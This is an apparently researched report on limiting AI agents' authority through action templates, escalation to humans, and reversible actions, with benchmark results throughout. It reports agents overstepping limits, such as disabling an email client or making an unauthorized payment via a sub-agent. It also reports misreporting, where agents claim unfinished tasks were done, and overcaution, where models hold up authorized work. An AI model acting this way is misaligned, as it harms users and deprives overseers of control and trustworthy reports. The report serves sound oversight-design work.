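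Security teams use a looser equivalent, incident playbooks, which set out the expected steps for common kinds of attack. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published playbooks for federal agencies in 2021, and commercial software automates many such workflows. A playbook may include a step such as containing an affected machine but leave the method to staff, which is too vague for a template. Huynh and colleagues also warn that choosing the right playbook doesn't make its actions safe, particularly when the evidence is incomplete.

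### Systems that work from a catalogue

The best production evidence comes from Narya, a system that predates current AI agents and that Microsoft began running in its Azure cloud in 2019. Narya predicts which physical machines will soon fail and tries to protect the virtual machines that customers rent on them (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020, *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions*).

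Narya's catalogue has six basic actions, such as moving running virtual machines to healthy hardware, and four preset combinations. Levy and colleagues considered letting Narya combine the basic actions freely but feared the effect on customers, so it tries only the presets or doing nothing. It learns from experience which choice works best for each kind of predicted failure. Separate rules cap how many machines in a cluster it may close to new customers for any one reason, limit how often it intervenes and prohibit some actions in certain cases.

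In March 2020, Narya reduced interruptions by about 26% compared with Microsoft's earlier fixed rules. Always making the best available choice would have reduced them by about 35%. Both figures compare ways of choosing within set limits, so they show that a system can learn a good deal without gaining new authority, but they don't measure how much the limits reduce performance.

About a fifth of Narya's predictions were wrong, which is a strong reason to limit it to actions that customers can tolerate even when nothing needed fixing. When Microsoft tested a type of restart that keeps virtual machines intact, Narya tried it on 51 machines but never completed it, because each machine failed a precondition check. Microsoft's *Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime* describes a successor that began operating in 2024 and reduced reboots by at least a further 36%.

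Instead of limiting a system to a fixed catalogue of actions, designers can limit it to actions that can be undone. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of language-model agents that repair cloud services and may take any action that has an undo step. The system rejects other actions or replaces them with reversible ones, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. The agents that detect and diagnose failures have read-only access. Only one agent at a time may make changes, in batches of at most 20 commands.

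With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems (69%) on one benchmark and 9 of 18 (50%) on another, while the next-best agents solved about 46% and 9%. The second result somewhat overstates its skill, because in eight of those problems STRATUS relied on restarting the failed components to remove the artificially introduced fault, which might not work with a real one. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their rules may not catch every destructive action. A general rule covers situations that a catalogue's writers didn't foresee, but someone still has to classify each new action correctly. STRATUS is meant to work without human intervention, so it illustrates bounded scope rather than supervised automation as a whole.

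Huynh and colleagues give the language model the least authority of the three, since it only writes advice. Fixed rules determine how serious an alert is and which playbook applies. A separate component carries out the response, such as a time-limited firewall block. Medium-risk cases need a person's approval first.

In laboratory tests, the rules chose the intended severity and playbook in all 30 borderline cases. In a separate comparison, the rules and a fixed knowledge base produced analysis that met every automatic criterion in all 30 runs. Adding the language model reduced this to 18 of 30 and added 38 seconds on average. But the criteria measured conformity with predefined rules, which favored the rule-based version, and the model was very small, at 1.5 billion parameters. The test supports using plain rules for familiar alerts but provides little evidence about how a stronger model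 would handle unfamiliar ones. Huynh and colleagues also didn't run the system in a working network.

There is still little evidence about language-model systems that change live services. In *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) audited 22 language-model systems for operating online services and found that only two could make changes. Both could act only within set limits, and neither had a controlled comparison showing better results in production.

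### Can approving a type replace approving each instance?

Templates save work only if a person can approve "30-minute blocks under these conditions" once, instead of approving each block. The argument for doing so runs roughly as follows:

1. A person who approves an individual action relies on certain facts about it, such as its target, size and circumstances.
2. For some types of action, people can list those facts in advance and specify which values are acceptable.
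3. A program can check the facts before every action, and no action can bypass the check.
4. Any single action that passes is acceptable, even in the worst case.
5. Actions that pass remain acceptable when they accumulate or combine with other permitted actions.
6. The conditions that justified approval still hold when the action takes place.

If all six are true, approving each instance adds little protection and might even reduce it, because a person gets tired of making the same judgment hundreds of times and a program doesn't. The experiment with Anthropic's coding agent suggests that without a template, people often approve actions without paying attention. Type approval also concentrates their effort on one careful review, where it does the most good.

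However, a mistake in that review repeats at machine speed, because a badly written precondition fails the same way every time it applies, while tired analysts make scattered errors. Running totals limit the damage, and an overseer who watches the results may notice the pattern. The system can therefore remain supervised even when a template replaces approval of each action.

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) allows both forms of control. Its enforcement point admits an action only if the action carries either a verified token for that act or a "capability envelope". The proposal is conceptual and includes no measurements.

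### Where the argument can fail

A setting within the allowed range can still cause harm. The shop's block accepts any single address, but that address may belong to a university whose students all reach the internet through one gateway. Huynh and colleagues designed their system with such shared addresses in mind. An attacker on the campus network could also trigger the block deliberately. The limit on successful logins helps, but it won't protect students who haven't logged in that day.

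Free text is much harder to control. Surapani and colleagues describe an email call that passes every format check even though its message contains customer data from another task. A template that accepts arbitrary text may permit far more than its approver realizes, and one that accepts an arbitrary command barely limits the action at all. The case for type approval is strongest when an action has few parameters and each has a short list of possible values.

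Actions that are each permitted can cause harm in combination. An agent may have permission to read a confidential file and to send email, though nobody intended it to read the file and then email the contents. A cap on the number of emails wouldn't prevent this, because one email is enough to leak the file. Some research systems label confidential data and block it from reaching certain destinations. Labels help less when the agent infers something new, as when an assistant with access to someone's calendar, location and contacts works out a relationship that none of them reveals alone.

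This is probably the weakest part of the argument for AI agents. Surapani and colleagues rated ten families of security mechanisms on whether they limit what an agent can accumulate over a task, and none scored better than "partial". The shop's system is safer here because it has only a few actions, and people can examine how those actions interact. For instance, if it restarted every copy of the login service in the same minute, nobody could log in, so the restart template should require at least one copy to keep running.

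**Delegation to sub-agents.** An agent working on a large task often delegates parts of it to other agents, and it can fail to pass on the restrictions. In another example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarize invoices from an inbox, and one message requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the task is read-only, and the sub-agent, which holds valid credentials, makes the payment.

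Each handover should be able to narrow the agent's authority but never widen it. With some access tokens, a holder can add restrictions before passing the token on but can't remove any. Common platforms don't always provide this. According to Surapani and colleagues, a collaborating agent in Amazon's Bedrock Agents works under the permissions of its assigned role, not under a narrower version of what the user delegated. Sub-agents' actions also have to count toward the same limits. If five of them each had a separate limit of 20 blocks an hour, the shop's real limit would be 100 an hour.

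An approved template can become outdated even if nobody changes it. Levy and colleagues give the example of a processor that slows down. This can warn of an imminent failure, so a rule that responds to it may work well at first. If a later update slows processors deliberately to save energy, the same rule starts to disrupt healthy machines while still passing every check.

An expiry date means someone has to review the template again, but a template can become outdated the day after its review, so the shop's template also lapses when the login system or firewall software changes. Narya instead keeps trying each permitted alternative, typically in 5 to 10% of cases, to check whether its preferred action is still the best. This is sensible when all the alternatives are fairly harmless.

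Authority can also become outdated within a single task. Surapani and colleagues observe that a call that is valid as a task's first step may be invalid by the fiftieth, because the user has changed the instructions or the work is already complete. A permission should therefore end with its task, even if the underlying credential remains valid longer.

### The cost of a narrow scope

Every limit also excludes some useful actions. Suppose the shop receives 200 alerts a week and its templates cover 160. Analysts handle the other 40, which takes ten hours at 15 minutes each. A template for restarting stuck background jobs might cover 20 more alerts and save five hours a week, with little harm from mistakes. A template for isolating production servers might cover four and save one hour. If it took the shop offline even once a year by isolating the wrong server, the loss could easily exceed the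 52 hours it saves in a year.

A narrow scope takes up analyst time, and it can also increase the harm from a real attack, because a compromised server may keep sending out customer data while the alert waits for a person. A fair comparison of narrow and broad scopes has to include the damage during the delay as well as the damage from wrong actions.

Restrictions also have indirect drawbacks. Azure had 51 hand-written rules for predicting failures, and Levy and colleagues found the growing number burdensome to manage and tune. Frequent requests for permission can lead people to grant broad, lasting approvals, and cumbersome registration can lead staff to run unregistered agents outside all the controls. Surapani and colleagues therefore want evaluations of such limits to measure wrongly refused actions, delay and the burden on users, as well as attacks prevented. They note that the field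 has no agreed criteria for this.

Templates may improve performance on the tasks they cover. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) reports a pilot in which agents configured computer networks through different interfaces. They tended to succeed more often on a routine task when the interface offered operations that engineers had already written and tested, though the estimates were imprecise, with only 20 runs for each type of interface. The interface made no difference to collateral damage, which depended on how well the network isolated its users from one another. Templates therefore don't remove the need for enforced boundaries.

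A company can start with a narrow set of approved actions and use its records to decide what to add. If analysts have approved the same kind of request 50 times without changing it, that kind of request is a good candidate for a template. The approvals alone don't show that it is safe, since the analysts may have stopped reading the requests. Someone should examine the results of those 50 actions before adding the template.

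## Escalation: when the system must hand a decision to a person

Limits set beforehand won't fit every case. An alert may match no template, or it may match one and still look wrong. Escalation means handing such cases to a person. The system may lack either the authority or the competence to decide them. For example, the online shop's response system might have overwhelming evidence that a server is compromised but no permission to isolate it. It does have permission to block an address, but it may not have enough evidence to tell an attack from a customer's faulty app.

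Escalation differs from a scheduled approval step, where every case stops at the same point. Having a manager sign every refund is an approval step, while a system that pays refunds under $100 and passes larger ones to the manager is escalating. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) calls for human involvement to be "event-driven" in this way, because continuous involvement would cancel the efficiency gains of automation. An alarm only informs. For example, a shop's system might block an address and notify an analyst without waiting for an answer.

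Whether a request to a person counts as approval or escalation depends partly on which process we look at. The analyst must approve every isolation of a production server, so the request is a scheduled step in the isolation process. But most alerts never lead to an isolation, so the same request is an escalation in the alert-handling process.

An escalation also needs a recipient. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) proposes expanding a system's autonomy only where each safeguard has a measurable signal, a preset response and "a clearly assigned escalation owner". A shared inbox that nobody is responsible for checking doesn't meet the last condition. AWS recommends that each request describe the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and the steps taken so far, so that the reviewer can decide quickly.

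### What should trigger it

| Trigger | Example in the online shop | What can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside scope | An alert about a database, for which no template exists | The enforcement point that checks each action |
| Budget exceeded | The 21st block in an hour | A counter |
| Irreversible action | Deleting a hijacked account along with its order history | A list of action types that people marked in advance |
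| Low confidence | Failed logins that could be an attack or a faulty app | The model's own estimate, or a separate program that scores the case |
| Conflicting instructions | Standing orders to restart a stalled payment service and to change nothing during a sale | Occasionally a rule check, but usually the model |

A separate program can detect the scope, budget and irreversibility triggers without relying on the model's judgment. Low confidence is harder to detect because it requires a trustworthy measure of confidence. HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight* documents a platform whose agents can adjust factory equipment. A language model gives a confidence value between 0 and 1, and the action moves to a stricter level of oversight if the value is below a threshold. The platform's rule-based agents produce no such value, so the threshold doesn't affect them.

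Conflicting instructions may be the hardest to detect mechanically, since each can look reasonable alone.

The system's question should also match its reason for escalating. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) separates requests for permission ("May I permanently delete this file?") from requests for a missing fact ("Which of the two files do you mean?"). In one test, agents that stopped to ask something always received the same sentence of approval. This was enough for the agent to carry out the action after 117 of 120 simple permission questions, but after only a third of questions about timing, which a plain "yes" doesn't answer.

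### How likely an error has to be

A case that the system is allowed to decide should go to a reviewer only if the review is worth its cost. Let p be the chance that the proposed action is wrong, L the loss if it is, q the chance that a reviewer catches the error, and c the cost of the review, including the delay.

- If the system acts alone, the expected loss is pL.
- If it asks, the expected loss is c + p(1 − q)L, because errors that the reviewer misses still do harm.

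Asking is cheaper when c + p(1 − q)L < pL, which simplifies to

**p × q × L > c.**

With L = $2,000, q = 0.7 and c = $20, the system should escalate when p exceeds 20 / (0.7 × 2,000), or about 1.4%, so a system that is 98% sure should still escalate. For an action with a possible loss of $50,000, the threshold falls to about 0.06%. For a wrong block that costs the shop $5, review is never worthwhile, because even if the system were certain to be wrong, a review would be worth only $3.50.

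The reviewer's catch rate matters as much as the size of the loss. Testers of Anthropic's coding agent had a catch rate of 13.6%. At that rate, the escalation threshold rises from 1.4% to 7.4%, so fewer cases are worth escalating. Improving the review would usually be better than accepting the higher threshold.

Reviewers can also reject correct actions. If they reject a fraction r of them, at a cost of V each, the condition becomes pqL > c + (1 − p)rV. With r = 5% and V = $100, the threshold in the main example rises to about 1.8%.

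Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) use a different approach to derive a similar rule in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*. They look for the policy that asks for help as rarely as possible while limiting how often the agent acts alone when help would have improved its output. They prove that the best policy is to ask when the probability that help would improve the output, which corresponds to p × q here, is above a threshold. An agent's uncertainty alone isn't enough reason to ask, because asking is pointless if the person doesn't know the answer either.

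The formula also needs an accurate p. Suppose a system estimates a 1% chance of error for a group of actions, but 5% of them are wrong. It will act alone to save $20 per action, when a review would have avoided an average loss of 0.05 × 0.7 × $2,000 = $70. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a threshold for a weaker model that can pass work to a stronger one, and also finds that success depends on calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies.

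### Methods for estimating when to ask

In **selective prediction**, a model declines to answer when its confidence is too low. People use past cases to set the cutoff, balancing how many cases the model answers against how accurate those answers are. The method estimates p but does not account for q.

**Learning to defer** trains a system to either decide each case itself or pass it to an expert, whose decision replaces the system's. Because this method can take into account which cases the expert handles well, it gets closer to estimating p × q. It needs records of the expert's decisions, which become outdated if the expert changes.

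**Conformal prediction** produces a set of possible answers instead of one. It uses past cases with known answers to size the sets so that they contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 95%. The KnowNo method, which Kiyani and colleagues summarize, applies this to what a user might have meant and asks for help whenever more than one meaning remains. For the shop, a set containing both "attack" and "faulty app" would send the case to the analyst. The 95% is an average over all cases, so the rate may be much lower for an unusual type of alert. The average also holds only if new cases resemble the past ones.

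An experiment with multiple-choice questions compared several such methods. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, had three language models debate each question for up to four rounds. After each round, their method found past debates in a similar state, computed a cautious estimate of how often the leading answer had been right, and accepted the answer only if that estimate was high enough. Otherwise the question would go to a person. These are the results on a set of hard reasoning problems called BIG-Bench Hard:

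| Method | Share answered without a person | Accuracy on those | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' method | 84.4% | 96.4% | 3.0% |
| Selective prediction | 99.9% | 91.7% | 8.3% |
| Conformal risk control, a relative of conformal prediction | 100% | 91.6% | 8.4% |

For every 100 questions, the new method deferred about 15 more than selective prediction and gave about five fewer wrong answers, so roughly one in three extra deferrals prevented an error. However, the experiment allowed wrong answers on up to 33% of these questions, so the other methods did not need to defer much. When Wang and colleagues tuned a simple confidence threshold to answer the same share of questions, it was 96.5% accurate. The new method's advantage therefore came from deferring more questions, not from choosing better which ones to defer. On MuSR, a harder set of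 reasoning problems, the new method answered only 9% of questions. Nobody reviewed the deferred questions, so the experiment did not measure q.

### Do AI agents ask when they should?

An agent carrying out a task has to notice for itself that something is missing, often halfway through, whereas a multiple-choice question gives it a fixed moment to decide whether to defer. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. They took tasks that strong models could usually solve and introduced three to five gaps into each, such as a missing value, an ambiguous request or a contradiction. One query asks for "quick pit stops" without defining how quick. The agent could ask a simulated human, which supplied the missing information only if the question addressed one of the gaps.

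The table shows how often each model solved a task within three attempts, first with all the information and then when it had to ask for what was missing.

| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, asking | Software tasks, full information | Software tasks, asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
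| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

These drops are partly due to the study's design, in which an agent fails a task if it misses a single gap. The share of gaps the agents asked about is more informative, ranging from 14% to 61% on database tasks and from 24% to 36% on software tasks. Many of their questions were also irrelevant. The results may not apply to the newer models that have replaced all four since the study appeared in April.

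Asking everything at the start wouldn't solve the problem, and neither would getting approval at launch. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the task description, it found 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it also had access to the database.

A system may also notice a problem and still not ask about it. In 45% of one category of its failures, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. Training can help. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for relevant questions and penalized irrelevant ones, it asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks.

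Pochampally's benchmark concerns permission more than missing facts. It has 156 short scenarios, many of them in pairs that differ in one feature, such as whether a file is moved to the trash or permanently deleted. Ten models first judged whether a proposed action should go ahead, then received 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. Every model asked the user less often when acting than when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the largest drop, from 47.5% of cases to 4.2%. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause isn't clear. But a questionnaire about proposed actions is evidently a poor guide to how often an agent will stop and ask.

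Agents can also escalate too often. Pochampally cites SteerBench-Work, a benchmark in which models judged proposed actions. The models wrongly held up authorized work far more often than they allowed unsafe work.

### The objection from self-knowledge

These results support a basic objection to escalation as a safeguard. A system has to detect its own limits to hand over a decision, but many of its worst errors happen because it fails to detect them.

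*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week trial in which twenty researchers tried to make AI agents misbehave. One agent had no tool for deleting a confidential email, so it disabled its entire email client, without properly checking that the information was gone. Others reported finishing tasks they had not finished. The paper places the agents at the second level of a scale by Mirsky, one of the team, below the level that requires an agent to recognize when a situation exceeds its competence and hand over control. Yet the same agents often asked for detailed instructions even after being told to work independently, so they weren't simply reluctant to ask.

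Other programs can do part of the work of deciding when to escalate. A counter detects the 21st block whether or not the model is uncertain about it, and an enforcement point can refuse an unlisted action and send it to a person. Written rules also help. When Pochampally gave three models explicit policies on when to ask, they were 97% to 100% accurate, and their only errors were unnecessary questions. Even so, a separate program should apply such rules wherever possible.

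Kiyani and colleagues built a separate program that estimates the chance of error in each case and learns from the results when the agent gets help. It also requests help on a small random share of cases that look safe, since otherwise it would never learn about mistakes there. In tests on four tasks with three models, its best versions requested help less often than the models did on their own, at the same rate of missed opportunities. The models were fairly weak by current standards, and in the mathematics task a stronger AI system stood in for the human helper.

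This reply answers much of the objection, but not all. The university gateway passes every check in the shop's template, so no trigger fires when the system blocks it, and only the running totals and the overseer can contain the error.

### How much escalation people can handle

Suppose a system takes 1,000 actions a day and escalates 8% of them. If a reviewer spends six minutes on each case, the 80 cases fill an eight-hour shift, with no time for breaks or for watching anything else. At 10%, the work takes ten hours, and the backlog grows by 20 cases every day.

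Delays become serious well before reviews fill the shift, because cases arrive unevenly. In the simplest queueing model, where arrivals and handling times vary randomly, the average time from request to answer is 6 / (1 − u) minutes, where u is the share of the shift that reviews take up. If the system escalates 4% of actions, u is 0.5 and an answer takes 12 minutes on average. At 7.2%, u is 0.9 and the average is an hour. A reviewer under this pressure may also start approving requests without checking them.

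The cost of a review therefore includes the delay it causes for everyone else in the queue. If this delay raises c from $20 to $35, the threshold in the main example rises from 1.4% to 2.5%. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies several agents that send questions to the same person and can also look for missing information themselves. It proves that no rule based on each agent's situation alone is optimal, because the value of a question depends on which other questions are waiting. An agent with other work to do may benefit from asking early, since it can continue while it waits and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. In 864 simulated cases, the paper's method reduced total cost by 18–31% on average compared with three standard rules for when to ask. The model assumes that the person's answers are always correct.

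The same paper mentions OpenTable, whose customer-service agents follow escalation rules with thresholds that staff can adjust when they are short-staffed. This makes sense for doubtful cases inside the action envelope, though it means the system acts alone most often when the fewest people are available. Cases outside the envelope must still go to a person, however busy the reviewers are, because the system has no authority to decide them. If there are too few reviewers, the company must let those cases wait, add reviewers or give the system less work.

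### When nobody answers

Every escalation needs a fallback for when no person responds in time.

| Fallback | What the system does | Where it fits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Keeps the request open and doesn't act | Work that can wait, such as a routine update | The situation may have changed by the time someone approves |
| Cancel | Drops the action and records that nobody answered | Actions that someone can easily request again | Necessary work doesn't happen |
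| Proceed | Acts as if a person had approved | Actions that were already inside the envelope | Silence counts as consent |
| Go to a safe state | Takes a limited protective step that people approved in advance | Cases where doing nothing also causes harm | The step may do damage itself, or no safe state may exist |

Products commonly offer the option to proceed when nobody replies. HiveMQ calls actions that wait for a reply "supervised", and under its recommended settings they go ahead if nobody answers within five minutes. Continuing after a timeout is also the platform's built-in default. For high-impact actions, such as stopping a production line, the documentation recommends rejection on timeout. For overnight work, it suggests a short timeout followed by "continue", but only where running without approval is acceptable.

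"Proceed on timeout" undermines escalation because the system makes decisions reserved for a person whenever that person doesn't answer in time. Its real action envelope therefore includes everything it escalates, after a short delay. In Baum and Laux's terms, a gate has become a switch. If a reviewer answers half the requests in time and catches 70% of the errors in those, review stops only 35% of errors, and it stops none at night, when there is no reviewer. An attacker could exploit this by waiting until the reviewer goes home or by flooding the queue with false alerts.

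A delay before acting can be legitimate. If the system already has authority to restart a service, it can announce the restart and give the analyst five minutes to veto it. This is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and is ordinary on-the-loop supervision of an action inside the envelope.

A company can plan for emergencies without treating silence as approval. The strongest case for proceeding without an answer is that waiting can be disastrous, as when a compromised server is sending out customer data and holding the request to isolate it lets the leak continue. The company could pre-approve a template that slows the server's outgoing traffic for 15 minutes while the request remains open. If the analyst doesn't answer within two minutes, the request could go to an on-call engineer, in line with AWS's advice to use a second reviewer or a safe default. Whoever approves the isolation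 should see current evidence, since an approval based on an hour-old alert may no longer make sense.

### Taking over a car

Escalation is especially hard when a car at SAE Level 3 prompts its driver to take over, because the driver may not have been watching the road and has very little time, and the car can't hold its position while it waits.

If the car gives ten seconds' warning at 70 miles an hour, it travels about 1,000 feet in the time the driver has to notice the signal, look up, understand the traffic and take the controls. The car must keep driving safely throughout, so it has to warn the driver before it reaches the limit of what it can handle. This is feasible when the limit is predictable. If the approved stretch of highway ends in two miles, the car can give more than a minute's warning.

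When a load falls off a truck 200 feet ahead, the driver has about two seconds to respond. In the threshold formula, q is now the chance that the driver responds correctly in the time available, and with only two seconds it may be close to zero. A startled driver who grabs the wheel might even make things worse. The car has to brake or steer by itself, and the request to the driver can at most help with what happens afterward.

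At SAE Level 4, the car must be able to reach a safe condition by itself if nobody takes over. At Level 3, the driver is responsible for this fallback, but may have fallen asleep. A manufacturer can add an automatic stop to a Level 3 car, but a car that stops in a highway lane could be hit from behind.

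## Reversibility: what it takes for an action to be undone

Some wrong actions, like the online shop's block on a university gateway, pass every check without a person reviewing them. The harm they do then depends largely on whether someone can undo them.

### Four parameters

Calling an action reversible means little without saying which state people can restore, how fast, at what cost and with what probability. Let G be the set of acceptable states. An action is reversible with respect to G, T, C and p if, after the action, some available procedure leads back to a state in G within time T, at a cost of at most C, with probability at least p.

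Here is how the shop's three actions might look, with invented figures.

| Action | State that people can restore | Time | Cost | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block an address for 30 minutes | The customer's access | 1 minute if the analyst lifts the block, otherwise 30 | Almost nothing | Over 99.9% |
| Restart a service | A running service, without any unsaved work | 5 minutes | Re-entering the lost work | 98% |
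| Isolate a production server | The server's connection to customers | 20 minutes | Sales lost during the outage | Unknown, because nobody has tested it |

The choice of G is the easiest to get wrong. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a new version of a payment service that gradually fills its memory, which slows payments, and customers' retries then make the congestion worse. Going back to the old version removes the cause, but they count the recovery as complete only once the service meets its targets again and the queues behind it have returned to an acceptable state.

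### Undo, compensation, expiry and backups

*Mnemosyne* (2026), a design for checking and repairing AI-generated workflows, distinguishes exact undo, compensation, and restoring a saved copy. Automatic expiry is a fourth method.

An **exact undo** applies an inverse operation. If the analyst deletes a firewall rule that the system has just added, the firewall is as it was before.

**Compensation** is a new action that offsets an earlier one. A refund returns the customer's money, but the payment and the refund both stay on the bank statement, and the customer may have gone overdrawn before the refund arrived.

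With **automatic expiry**, an effect ends by itself unless someone renews it, as the shop's 30-minute block does. This is the only one of the four that works even if nobody notices the mistake. It suits temporary conditions such as blocks and access rights. A deletion can't expire, but a provider can delay it by hiding the data at once and erasing it a few days later.

**Restoring from a backup** returns a whole system to an earlier state, which also removes legitimate changes made since then. If the shop restores last night's database, it loses today's orders. Restoring also can't undo effects outside the system, such as emails sent or payments made. *Mnemosyne* therefore pairs restoration with compensation. It also keeps the original records and adds each compensation as a new entry, so a repair can't destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

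### Sagas

Database researchers worked out the theory of compensation in the 1980s. A database transaction is a group of operations that either all take effect or all fail. To guarantee this, the database usually locks the records involved until the transaction ends, so a transaction that lasts for hours can block others that need the same records.

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting such a transaction into shorter ones, T₁ to Tₙ, each of which releases its records when it finishes. Every step Tᵢ that might need reversing has a compensating transaction Cᵢ. The database then guarantees one of two outcomes. Either the whole sequence T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ runs, or it stops after some step j and the database runs the compensations in reverse order:

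T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

Their example is an airline booking. Suppose a flight has 40 reservations and a saga adds one, making 41. Two other customers then book, making 43. To cancel the saga's seat, the compensation must subtract one, leaving 42. Restoring the old value of 40 would erase the other two customers' bookings. The correct set of bookings never existed before, so compensation aims for an acceptable state rather than the original one.

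The drawback is that other people can see and act on the intermediate states. If the saga reserves the last seat on a flight and later releases it, a traveler who found the flight full in the meantime may already have booked with another airline.

A compensation can also fail, for example because its code has a bug. The saga then can't finish or be cancelled. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest keeping a second version of the code, written differently, or having a programmer correct the error by hand. They call manual repair "definitely not an elegant solution, but it is a practical one". An automated undo therefore needs its own way to escalate failures to a person.

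### Reachability in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, later defined reversibility in terms of which states the program can still reach. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) restricted an exploring program to behavior from which it could get back with at least a chosen probability. Under such a rule, a rover shouldn't drive into a crater that it probably can't climb out of.

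Krakovna and colleagues (2018) saw a problem with penalizing an agent only for losing its way back to the starting state. Once that state is out of reach, further damage adds no penalty. They proposed comparing the agent's current state c with the state b that would have resulted if it had done nothing:

d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(b, s) − R(c, s), 0)

The sum covers every state s in the set S. R(x, s) is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher the sooner the agent can get from x to s. The result d is the average loss of reachability the agent has caused, so breaking a second vase adds to it even though the first already could not be repaired.

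These definitions need a model of the possible states and the paths between them, which nobody has for a company network. They also measure only whether the system can return to an earlier state, not whether anyone will notice that it should.

### Rollback in STRATUS

Current systems for AI agents rely on specific undo steps instead. Chen and colleagues turned this approach into a formal guarantee for STRATUS, their group of agents that repair cloud services. They call it transactional no-regression. It uses a severity score for the state of the service:

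μ = w₁ × (active alerts) + w₂ × (broken service agreements) + w₃ × (lost capacity)

The weights w are positive, and a total outage counts as infinitely severe. Before each repair attempt, STRATUS records the current state. It then runs a batch of commands and measures the severity again. If the severity is no higher than before, STRATUS keeps the changes. Otherwise, an undo agent goes through a list of the recorded changes, starting with the latest, and restores each affected part. Chen and colleagues prove by induction that the severity after any completed attempt is never higher than when the agents first detected the failure.

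The proof rests on three assumptions:

- Only one agent can change the service at a time.
- The undo restores the recorded state exactly.
- Each attempt has a limited number of commands.

The proof depends mostly on exact restoration, because a system that can perfectly undo every harmful attempt can't end up worse off. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult when an application keeps its own internal state or interacts with the outside world. The single-writer rule applies only to the agents, so the proof doesn't cover an engineer who changes the same service during a repair.

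The guarantee also permits temporary harm. In one of the paper's examples, a bad software update raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then 30 before the undo brings it back to 15. The peak counts as hidden in the proof because the other agents never see it, but customers would. The score counts only alerts, service agreements and capacity, so a repair that silently corrupted the shop's order records could pass the test unless a separate rule against destructive commands stopped it.

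Undo made the agents much more effective. The full system solved nine of 13 repair problems, but only two when it had a single attempt at each. When it could retry but not undo, it solved three, because each failed repair left the service in a worse state for the next attempt. The test was small and used simulated failures. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the wider field, similarly found that the evidence for such reliability practices in agent applications comes mainly from code repositories and testbeds.

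### Knowing what happened, and waiting before acting

An agent can't undo an action correctly without determining whether the action took effect. Suppose an agent charges a customer $1,200, the payment goes through, and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If the agent retries without checking, it charges the customer twice.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of fault by running the same tasks with and without it, in 2,880 pairs of trials. The agents completed 83.5% of the tasks under normal conditions. When the confirmation went missing, they recovered in only 46.7% of the cases they had handled correctly without the fault. Agents that just retried duplicated the effect in 53% of trials.

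Keeping a log of attempted changes on the agent's side barely helped, because the agent couldn't tell from the log whether the remote change had gone through. Attaching a unique number to each request, so that the server can detect repeats, worked better. This eliminated duplicates on the three services that supported it, but had no effect on services that ignored the number. The main test used small models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, but Sah and colleagues found that commercial models had the same gap between doing a task and recovering from a fault.

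Some effects cannot be undone, so it may be best to hold back the actions that cause them. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes an agent's local changes on a separate copy and places its outgoing messages in an outbox. When the task is finished, the system checks all the steps together, then either releases everything or discards it. In 45 test tasks that led to a policy violation, it stopped every violation before it took effect, while adapted versions of existing defenses stopped 14. Rolling back local changes took about four milliseconds. *Planarian* (2026) presents a related tool that lets users and agents save, restore and branch an agent's whole working environment.

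An outbox works only if the task can continue without a reply. An agent that needs a supplier's price before it can place an order must send the question.

### Does reversibility turn an error into a mere cost?

The usual argument for letting a system act first is that a reversible error creates only the work of undoing it. This assumes that someone notices the error while it can still be undone. Ghanem therefore includes both reversibility and verifiability, or how well people can check the result, among five criteria for granting autonomy.

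Suppose the shop keeps backups for seven days and finds half of all errors within five days. If it finds the remaining errors at a constant rate, the share that it finds too late is

2^(−7/5) ≈ 0.38,

or 38%. A constant rate is probably optimistic, since obvious errors come to light first and the rest are harder to spot. Suppose instead that staff notice 40% of errors at once and find the others slowly, with half of those taking more than 19 days. Half of all errors still come to light within five days, but the later ones take much longer.

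| How long the backups last | Found too late, at a constant rate | Found too late, with 40% noticed at once |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 76% | 56% |
| 7 days | 38% | 46% |
| 14 days | 14% | 36% |
| 30 days | 1.6% | 20% |

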